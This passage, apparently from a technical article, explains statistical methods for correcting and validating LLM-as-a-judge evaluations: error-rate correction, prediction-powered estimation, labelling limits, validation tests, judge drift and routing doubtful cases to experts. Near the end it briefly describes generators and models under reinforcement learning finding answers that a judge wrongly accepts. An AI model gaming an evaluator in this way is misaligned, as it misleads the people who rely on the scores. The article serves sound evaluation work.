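In words, the true rate is the observed rate minus the false-pass rate, divided by the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives

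- new assistant: (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%
- old assistant: (0.684 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 64%

which are the true rates in the right order.

In practice, the company has to estimate t and f from labelled answers, and dividing by t − f magnifies any error in those estimates. With 500 expert labels for the new assistant, about 300 would be for good answers and 200 for bad ones. Even with 10,000 machine verdicts, the corrected score would have a margin of error of ±7.0 points. The correction removes the bias, but the company would have done better to use the 500 expert labels alone, which would give a margin of ±4.3 points.

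### Each system needs its own error rates

Measuring t and f once and reusing them for every system would save many labels, but it can rank the systems in the wrong order. If the company applied the old assistant's error rates to both assistants, the new one's corrected score would be (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 66.7%, above the old one's 64%. If it applied the new assistant's rates to both, the new one would again wrongly score higher, at 60% against 56.8%.

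A shared correction can never change the order. When both systems have the same t and f,

corrected difference = (p₁ − p₂) / (t − f)

so for any judge that passes good answers more often than bad ones, the corrected difference has the same sign as the raw one. It is also larger, which makes a wrong ranking look more convincing.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with a known answer key. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, showed it as 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction with shared error rates widened this false deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

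This happened because Mistral Large could hardly tell Gemma's good answers from its bad ones. The judge's t − f was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Family preference doesn't explain the result, because the other judge, Gemma 4 31B, is from the same family as Gemma 3 and also wrongly put it behind. Measuring the error rates separately for each model brought the estimate to −0.2 points, but the interval, from −63.5 to +52.8, was too wide to be useful.

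Fiedler recommends reporting t − f for each system, along with the difference between systems and its margin of error. These figures clearly revealed the problem on biology but were less helpful on mathematics, where the two models were practically tied. The difference in t − f between them was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When two systems are close, a difference in t − f that could be chance is therefore not enough to justify sharing error rates. Checking this difference also requires labels for each system, which removes much of the saving expected from sharing.

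### Adding the average gap between people and the judge

Prediction-powered estimation, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the error rates. It starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between people and the judge:

estimate = judge's mean over N items + mean of (human label − judge's verdict) over m labelled items

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers from the new assistant. On another 500, chosen at random, it passes 71% and the experts pass 61%. The experts' pass rate is 10 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 10 = 60%. The experts' labels alone would have given 61%. The judge passed slightly more of the labelled answers, which suggests that they happened to be a little better than the rest, and the method corrects for that.

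The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes, because they cancel on average between the two terms. This requires the labelled items to be a random sample of the same system's answers. The earlier example used the same idea. The judge there wrongly favoured the new assistant on 50 of 500 pairs and the old one on 25, so the average gap was −5 points.

The correction applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help to screen individual answers or to give a model reliable feedback on each one during training.

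If the N items and the m labelled items are separate, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / m.

For the new assistant, this is 0.21 / 10,000 + 0.21 / 500. The second term makes up 95% of the total, so ten times as many machine verdicts would hardly change the result.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than human labels alone, since its errors add variance. The remedy is to give its verdicts a weight λ:

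estimate = human mean over m + λ × (judge's mean over N − judge's mean over m)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. This table compares the methods for the new assistant, with 500 labels and 10,000 machine verdicts:

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | ±7.0 points |
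| Human labels only | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±4.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±3.7 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that part of this order holds generally. In large samples, prediction-powered estimation is more precise than error-rate correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, and using the best weight makes it more precise still. For judges that rate answers on a scale, they suggest estimating the average human score for each machine score separately, because people may see a bigger difference between 2 and 3 than between 1 and 2.

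They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, the researchers treated 10% of the votes (41 to 49) as known and estimated the win rate across all the votes, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the 90% intervals from the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The intervals from error-rate correction always contained it, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates. The weighted prediction-powered intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

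That result is good for validity, but the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 seem to have added no precision, since a standard calculation from the 41 to 49 human votes alone gives an interval about 25 points wide. In the sample, GPT-5.2's t − f was only 0.14 for the comparison with Qwen3-235B, which is close to guessing.

On Fiedler's biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the weighted method found the right winner but overstated its lead. It put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7, while the true lead was 4.8 points, just below the interval. The method is unbiased on average, so an unlucky draw of labelled questions may explain the miss.

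### How many human labels a judge saves

The gain from even the best weight has a simple upper limit. If machine verdicts are free and unlimited, the judge's long-run average is known exactly, and the only remaining uncertainty comes from the m labelled items. The variance is then

[Var(human) − 2λ Cov(human, judge) + λ² Var(judge)] / m.

This is smallest when λ = Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge), and substituting that value gives

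Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / m

where ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(human) / m, so the judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In a close comparison without ties, where each system wins about half the time, the correlation follows directly from exact agreement, as ρ = 2 × agreement − 1. This makes it possible to translate familiar agreement figures into savings:

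| Exact agreement | Correlation | Saving in human labels | Labels needed to match 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 1.3-fold | 7,500 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 2.0-fold | 5,100 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3-fold | 1,900 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25-fold | 400 |

This considerably reduces the company's saving on its pairwise comparison. The 19-fold saving calculated earlier holds only if 10,000 machine verdicts, checked against 500 expert labels, are worth as much as 10,000 expert verdicts. With a judge that agrees with the experts 85% of the time, matching the precision of 10,000 expert comparisons takes about 5,100 expert labels. They would cost $25,500 instead of $50,000, so the saving is slightly less than 2-fold before adding the cost of running the judge.

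Adding 10,000 machine verdicts to only 500 expert labels narrows the margin of error on the win rate from ±4.4 points to about ±3.2. If the new assistant wins 52% of comparisons, the company still can't distinguish that from a tie. The judge is far from replacing the experts here, but it is good value. For $150, it makes the 500 labels as informative as about 940, and the extra 440 would have cost $2,200.

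### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues show that the saving is small in precisely the situation where people most want it, when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge. They assume that

- both the human labels and the judge's verdicts are pass or fail,
- the labelled items are a random sample,
- the estimate has to be unbiased, and
- the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are good.

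Under these conditions, no method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many machine verdicts it uses.

Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good and 10 are bad, and the judge's verdict is right on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. In the best case, it marks all 10 bad answers as bad, along with 10 good ones. Half of the answers it marks as bad are then good, so people still have to check many answers to find out how many are bad. In this case, using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a factor of 1.8.

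The general argument has five steps, in which b is the share of the model's answers that are good:

1. Replace each verdict with r, the share of answers with that verdict that are good. If 95% of the answers that the judge passes are good, a pass becomes 0.95. This never lowers the correlation with the human labels.
2. Using r to predict the human label leaves an average squared error of E[r(1 − r)], so ρ² = 1 − E[r(1 − r)] / (b(1 − b)).
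3. Someone who guesses "good" with probability r is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r). The average squared error is therefore half the error rate of such guesses.
4. If the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are bad, Dorner and colleagues show that these guesses are too. Their error rate is at least 1 − b, so E[r(1 − r)] is at least (1 − b) / 2.
5. Substituting this into step 2 gives ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b), so the saving 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2b.

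Since b can't exceed 1, the saving can't exceed a factor of 2. For a model with 70% good answers, the limit is 1.4. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no unbiased method can beat the weighted prediction-powered estimate in this setting.

The measured savings were often well below a factor of 2. On MMLU, they passed 2 only when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, some came close to 2 but none reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers increased the savings a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, they slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on them, although how often its last condition holds changes over time.

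### When the limit doesn't apply

The theorem often doesn't apply to pairwise comparisons of similar systems, because b is then the system's win rate, which is close to 50%, and a judge that agrees with experts 85% of the time is well above that. The company's judge still saves only a factor of two, but this is due to its correlation of 0.7 rather than the theorem.

A judge that is much more reliable than the model it evaluates can save more human labels. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, Dorner and colleagues' limit on the saving becomes 2/ε. Suppose a small, cheap model gets 30 of 100 answers wrong and a stronger judge errs on 3. Then ε is 0.1, and the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 20. If it errs on 3% of good answers and 3% of bad ones, the actual factor is about 7. A company that uses small models to cut costs could therefore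 evaluate them cheaply with a large one.

The saving also depends on the task. JudgeBench uses balanced, two-way choices, for which kappa is about the same as the correlation. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 on it in tests by Norman and colleagues, which would correspond to a saving by a factor of about 4. On MT-Bench, where the answers are partly a matter of taste, the best kappa was 0.51, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4.

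A reference answer can make judging easier than answering, because it gives the judge knowledge that the model being judged lacks. Someone has to write the reference, but it can be reused for every model and every new version, while a label covers only one answer. Dorner and colleagues also point to specialised judges for tasks with plenty of training data.

The same mathematics applies when the cheap verdicts come from people. If crowdworkers provide the cheap verdicts and doctors provide the expensive ones, and the crowd's majority verdict is right less often than the model being evaluated, the crowd's labels can't reduce the doctors' work by more than half.

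### Tests against a safety limit

Sometimes the company needs only a yes or no, such as whether fewer than 10% of an assistant's answers are unsafe. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a test for this:

1. People label a small sample, which gives estimates of how often the judge flags unsafe answers and how often it wrongly flags safe ones.
2. These rates translate the limit into the judge's terms. If the judge flags 80% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones, an assistant exactly at the 10% limit would have 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17% of its answers flagged.
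3. The test subtracts a safety margin from the 17%, to allow for chance in both the verdicts and the estimated error rates. With 500 labels, 25 of them for unsafe answers, and 10,000 verdicts, the margin is about 2.5 points.
4. The assistant passes if the judge flags fewer than 14.5% of its answers.

The margin keeps the chance of passing an assistant that is at or over the limit to about 5%. This guarantee relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate when failures are rare. It also requires choosing the judge using separate data. A company that tries several judges on the same 500 labels and keeps the one that looks best will probably overestimate that judge's accuracy.

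Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely than one using only the human labels to pass a safe assistant. The judge in the example is far from meeting it. If 5% of the answers are unsafe, a judge that catches 90% of them could wrongly flag at most about 2% of safe answers and still meet the condition. When failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones, and the company has to estimate that rate from the same small sample.

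In experiments by Feng and colleagues, tests based on prediction-powered estimation usually passed safe models more often than their new test did. Both did much worse than an ideal test that uses the judge's exact error rates. They argue that the new test is still useful because it shows which kind of error makes a judge unsuitable.

### Setting bounds on the error rates

Accepting a little bias can improve estimates made from few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, choosing the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely while keeping the error rates within a plausible range. For example, if people found 25 unsafe answers and the judge had flagged 20 of them, the method would consider only detection rates between roughly 69% and 87%. This limit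 prevents an unusual small sample from producing an absurd estimate.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the bounds reduced the squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best methods without them. When Shen and colleagues also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately, the reduction reached about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A 9% reduction is about what 10% more labels would achieve, so for the company it would be equivalent to 50 extra labels, which would cost $250.

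Wrong bounds cause a bias that more data doesn't remove, so with enough labels the unbounded method is more accurate. Errors in the false-alarm rate are especially harmful when failures are rare. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a one-point error in the false-alarm rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as a one-point error in the detection rate. The bounded method takes its bounds from the same labels it uses for the estimate. This worked well in the experiments, but the paper's theory doesn't cover it.

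### Choosing which answers people label

The factor-of-two limit assumes a random sample of labels, but the judge's verdicts can also help evaluators choose which answers the experts label. If 5% of 10,000 answers are unsafe, the judge that flags 80% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones will flag about 1,350, of which nearly 30% are unsafe. Only about 1% of the other 8,650 are unsafe. A random sample of 500 would contain about 68 flagged answers and 432 unflagged ones, and the experts would learn very little from most of the unflagged ones.

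The company could instead have the experts label 200 flagged answers and 300 unflagged ones, each chosen at random within its group. If they find 60 unsafe answers in the first group (30%) and 3 in the second (1%), the overall rate is

0.135 × 30% + 0.865 × 1% = 4.9%.

The weights 0.135 and 0.865 are the groups' shares of all the answers, so oversampling the flagged answers doesn't bias the result. The margin is about ±1.4 points, compared with ±1.7 for the best prediction-powered estimate from a random sample and ±1.9 for human labels alone. Without a judge, a random sample would need twice as many labels to reach the same margin, which is slightly more than the 1.9-fold limit that the theorem sets for random labels in this case. If the company labelled only the flagged answers, it would never find the unsafe ones that the judge missed.

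*Metric Match* instead chooses items to estimate how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets and calculates how well the judge agrees with several other models on each one. It then sends people the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 data sets, this reduced the estimation error by an average of 18.7% compared with random selection, or achieved the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer labels. On a set of medical texts, it saved up to $1,042 in expert fees.

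The method assumes that a subset typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how they agree with people. If all the models misjudge the same kind of item, their agreement can't show whether the subset contains too many or too few such items. *Metric Match* also reduces the average error but no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate.

Choosing each item based on earlier labels is riskier. If the company stops sending pairs to its experts as soon as the new assistant is ahead, the usual margins of error no longer hold. Most prediction-powered methods assume that nobody looks at the votes before choosing the next pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes this assumption for rankings of several models, so experts can concentrate on the comparisons that are still uncertain. Its statistical guarantees hold even if the model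 of people's preferences that guides the process is wrong.

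## Validating a judge and choosing what people still check

The company can use a corrected average to work out which of its medical assistants is better, but the average doesn't show whether the judge can replace experts in the next round or screen answers that no expert will read. Three recent proposals describe tests a judge should pass before it does either. The tests detect different failures, so a judge can pass one and fail another.

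### Comparing the judge with a single expert

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge agrees with a group of raters about as well as one member of the group does. The test needs at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With experts A, B and C, it works like this:

1. Set A aside. On each item, compare the judge's label and A's label with those of B and C.
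2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches B and C at least as well as A does, and the share on which A matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from A's share, because the judge is cheaper. If the judge's share is significantly larger than what remains, the judge beats A.
4. Do the same for B and C, with a stricter threshold to allow for testing several people.
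5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Suppose that on 100 answers the judge does better than A on 10, A does better than the judge on 16, and they tie on 74. The judge then does at least as well as A on 84% of the answers, and A does at least as well as the judge on 90%. Calderon and colleagues suggest subtracting an allowance from A's share, set at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters such as students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2, the judge has to beat 70%, and its 84% is significantly higher (p = 0.004). With 0.1, it has to beat 80%, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.22).

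Many results therefore depend on the allowance. Across ten data sets, four models from 2024 failed on almost all of them when the allowance was below 0.05 and passed on almost all when it was above 0.3. The suggested values are largest when the raters are expensive experts, even though mistakes in their fields are often serious. Researchers may choose another value if they can justify it, and a company checking medical advice should probably choose a much smaller one.

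As an extreme case, suppose three experts agree completely that 10 of 100 answers are unsafe, and the judge calls every answer safe. It ties with each expert on 90 answers and loses on 10, so its share is 90% and theirs is 100%. With an allowance of 0.2 it only has to beat 80%, so it beats all three experts (p < 0.001) without catching any unsafe answers. Something similar happened with real summaries. Experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, and the small model Mistral 7B passed on this criterion because it also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight, and any safety check should use it.

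A pass also depends on how good the human raters are. GPT-4o passed on a task of naming the relationship between two words, even though it matched the majority label only 38% of the time, because the raters agreed on only 33% of items. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority label 68% of the time but failed. Careless raters make the test easier to pass, so a team should report how well its raters agree.

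A model can pass overall and still have a serious weakness. In one data set, six trained raters scored skin lesions on five features that help to identify melanoma. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six raters overall. The models generally did well on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders, which are standard warning signs.

Having two more experts label 100 of the company's 500 pairs would cost another $1,000. *AltRA-Test* (2026) makes scheduling easier because different people can label different items. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks that the swap does not meaningfully lower agreement within the group. About 100 items are often enough, and models passed the test in about half of the real settings.

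### A minimum protocol and Google's audit

Norman and colleagues propose a five-step protocol based on their study of 21 judges:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or another measure that corrects for chance, as the main figure.
2. Judge each pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature zero, with caching off so that the system can't return a stored reply.
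4. Use at least two test sets, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Three repeats in both orders would cost the company about $22.50 for 500 pairs, so there is little reason to skip them. But the limit of 0.10 is generous, because the earlier judge that gave 59% of wins to whichever answer came first would pass. The protocol sets no minimum kappa, and a team could complete it on public test sets without consulting its own experts. It also doesn't test for formatting bias or self-preference.

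Google published guidance in October 2026 that relies more on a team's own experts. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the guidance advises teams to score the same output several times and treat large swings as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous. It also advises them to compare the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance. Finally, it recommends giving each criterion its own judge, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and running at least two different models on each output.

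Google suggests that growing disagreement between judge models can reveal that one is deteriorating, without immediate human review. This works if only one model gets worse, but two models that share a weakness will keep agreeing. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

| Problem | Alternative annotator test | Minimum protocol | Google's audit |
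|---|---|---|---|
| The judge passes everything | Catches it if rare labels get extra weight | Catches it through kappa | Catches it through the comparison with experts |
| It favours the answer placed first | Shows only as lower agreement | Catches a strong bias | Repeating the same prompt misses it |
| It is poor at this particular task | Catches it | Catches it only if a test set resembles the task | Catches it |
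| It favours one assistant's model family | Shows only as lower agreement | Misses it | May catch it if the second model is unrelated |

All three mostly assess the judge's errors as a whole, so the company still needs the earlier count of how many errors favour each assistant.

### When the judge changes

These checks describe a judge only at the time they are run. Norman and colleagues present their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026, because providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. If the new assistant's score rises by 3 points after an unannounced update to the judge, the rise may come from the update rather than from any improvement in the assistant.

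The company can reduce this drift by requesting a dated version of the judge, where the provider offers one, or by running an open model on its own hardware. It should store the prompt and settings with the scores, because changing either can also cause drift. Providers eventually retire old versions, so requesting a dated one usually only postpones the change.

With a standing set of human-labelled items, the company can measure how a change to the judge affects its verdicts. Judging the same 500 pairs with a new version costs $7.50 and needs no new expert labels. Suppose 40 verdicts change, 28 from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, so agreement falls from 85% to 81.8%. A drop that small between two separate samples of 500 could easily be chance, but a 28-to-12 split on the same pairs is much less likely to be (p ≈ 0.02). If the company still wants to switch, it can rejudge earlier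 answers with the new version for $150 per 10,000 comparisons, which is safer than comparing scores from two different judges.

A judge that never changes can still become less accurate when the answers it grades change, and an old test set won't reveal this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix handles this problem. Its judges check short explanations of why Netflix is recommending a title, and assessed hundreds of thousands a week during a five-week test. The team started with about 900 human-labelled explanations, 54% of them failures. Failures are much rarer in normal output, so a realistic sample would have contained too few to measure how well the judges catch them.

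During tests, people also rate about 300 new explanations a week. If their agreement with the judge falls too far, the team retunes the judge's rubric. A model proposes changes based on the judge's mistakes. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), a Japanese summary of Netflix's own account, adds that a person must approve any change and that the team can quickly restore the previous version.

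Even with 300 labels a week, the margin of error is about ±4 points when agreement is near 85%, so a small drop in one week may be due to chance. At $5 each, those labels would cost the company $1,500 a week. If the company evaluated 10,000 comparisons a week, the labels and the model judge together would cost $1,650, about 30 times less than the $50,000 it would pay experts to judge them all. At 1,000 comparisons a week, the total would be only about 3 times less than the cost of experts.

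Another Netflix project uses a standing set of about 600 programme synopses. Before building it, writers worked through eight rounds of about 50 synopses each to agree on how to apply the criteria, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). daily.dev reports that the resulting system agrees with expert writers at least 85% of the time. That figure may overstate the agreement, because a language model combined the writers' scores into the final labels, and the writers reviewed only cases of substantial disagreement.

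### Sending doubtful cases to people

With routing, the judge's verdict stands in clear cases and experts check the doubtful ones, so people don't have to check every answer or a purely random sample. A case may count as doubtful if the verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped, if repeated runs or several judges disagree, or if the judge assigns its verdict a low probability. That probability is often unavailable. Norman and colleagues couldn't test whether their judges' confidence matched accuracy, because most of the providers hide the probabilities.

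Shivaram and Kale (2026), in *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel*, describe routing in a shopping assistant built by their own company, Wizard. The judge splits a request into requirements such as "waterproof" and "under $150", checks each one, and sends uncertain cases to people. Reviewing 25% of cases this way caught up to 69% of the mistakes, while a random sample of that size would catch 25% on average.

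Suppose the company did equally well with a judge that is wrong on 15% of 10,000 comparisons. Experts would read 2,500 of them for $12,500 and correct 1,035 of the 1,500 mistakes. The error rate would fall from 15% to 4.7%, and the company would spend about a quarter of what it would cost to use experts for everything. A cheaper judge couldn't reduce that below a quarter, because the expert review alone costs that much.

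Routing can only find mistakes that the judge is unsure about. Suppose 600 of the 1,500 mistakes come from a preference for bullet points so strong that the judge picks the bulleted answer every time, in either order. Repeating the comparison or swapping the order of the answers wouldn't send any of these to an expert. A second judge wouldn't help if it shared the preference, as most of Soumik's judges did. The reviewers would correct many of the other 900 mistakes, and the company might wrongly conclude that it had the problem under control.

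The company should therefore also send experts a random sample of the clear cases. Checking 200 of the 7,500 would cost $1,000. If the experts overturn 12 verdicts, the error rate among clear cases is about 6%, give or take 3 percentage points. If 11 of those 12 errors favoured the new assistant, they probably reflect a bias. The experts should decide before seeing the judge's verdict or reasoning, so that neither sways them.

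Some services can discard doubtful outputs. Netflix drops an explanation that still fails after three rewrites, because showing a misleading one does more harm than showing none. More than 75% of explanations pass within that limit. A medical assistant can't always do the same, since a patient with an urgent question still needs an answer.

### Matching the checks to the cost of an error

| Use | What a wrong verdict can do | What people still need to check |
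|---|---|---|
| Quick regression test | Waste a developer's time or let a bug reach the next test | Cases whose verdict changed |
| Public ranking | Put the wrong system ahead | A labelled sample for each system, especially close rivals |
| Training signal | Teach a model to repeat the mistake | New outputs throughout training |
| Clinical or safety approval | Harm someone | Everything the judge flags and a large sample of what it passes |

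A regression test checks whether a change to a prompt or program has made anything worse. Most of the judge's biases affect the old and new versions about equally, so they matter less here, unless the change makes answers longer or alters their format. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* suggests a fast, cheap judge for daily checks and a more powerful one for the final tests before release. Regression testing keeps most of the saving over human evaluation, because a stable judge and a modest set of labelled examples are usually enough.

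Public rankings need more care because they compare systems that differ in style and model family. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that judges significantly favoured search systems that use a language model to rank results. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) warns that judge-based benchmarks can produce rankings that look certain but are mostly noise. One of the paper's tests measures how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from the rubric it was supposed to apply.

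A benchmark publisher can leave uncertain results unranked. Fronset's benchmark ranks a model on a task only if the margin of error is within 0.2 points on a 10-point scale (*Evaluation Bias and Measurement Reliability*, 2026). About 74% of its results don't meet this standard. Results that meet it can still be biased. Across 54,334 judgments, the answer shown first scored 0.14 points higher on average than the one shown last, which is most of the permitted margin.

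In training, a model gets many chances to find what the judge wrongly accepts. Netflix's rewriting loop is a mild version of this, because the generator gets the judge's reason for each rejection and tries again. Suppose a judge misses 20% of bad explanations and a generator writes only bad ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of four drafts gets through is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%.

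In practice, a judge's misses aren't independent, and a rewrite can fix the problem in an answer. In tests by Kong and colleagues, fewer than half of the weakest generator's explanations passed even after 12 rewrites. Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a judge than repeated rewriting does, so the judge's accuracy on answers from before training is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers the model learns to write. People therefore need to keep labelling new answers.

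The judge's reasons matter too, because if it correctly rejects an explanation but names the wrong fault, the generator will change the wrong thing. Kong and colleagues therefore use another model to compare the judge's reasons with those of human raters. On 300 rejected explanations, this second model agreed with trained raters 98.6% of the time about whether the reasons matched.

A judge used for clinical or safety approval needs separate limits on how often it passes wrong outputs and how often it rejects correct ones. Even for film recommendations, Netflix weights the share of bad explanations caught three times as heavily as the share of good ones passed. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a research centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that 14 judges recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of wrong ones. If 500 of 10,000 medical answers were wrong,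 a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 92% of the time but pass 375 of the wrong answers.

To approve an assistant, the company needs to know how many unsafe answers remain among those the judge passes. If experts check 300 of these at random and find none unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.1%, experts would have to check about 3,000 answers and find none unsafe, which would cost $15,000. That alone would cut the saving on 10,000 answers to about 3-fold, before the company pays anyone to read the answers the judge flagged.
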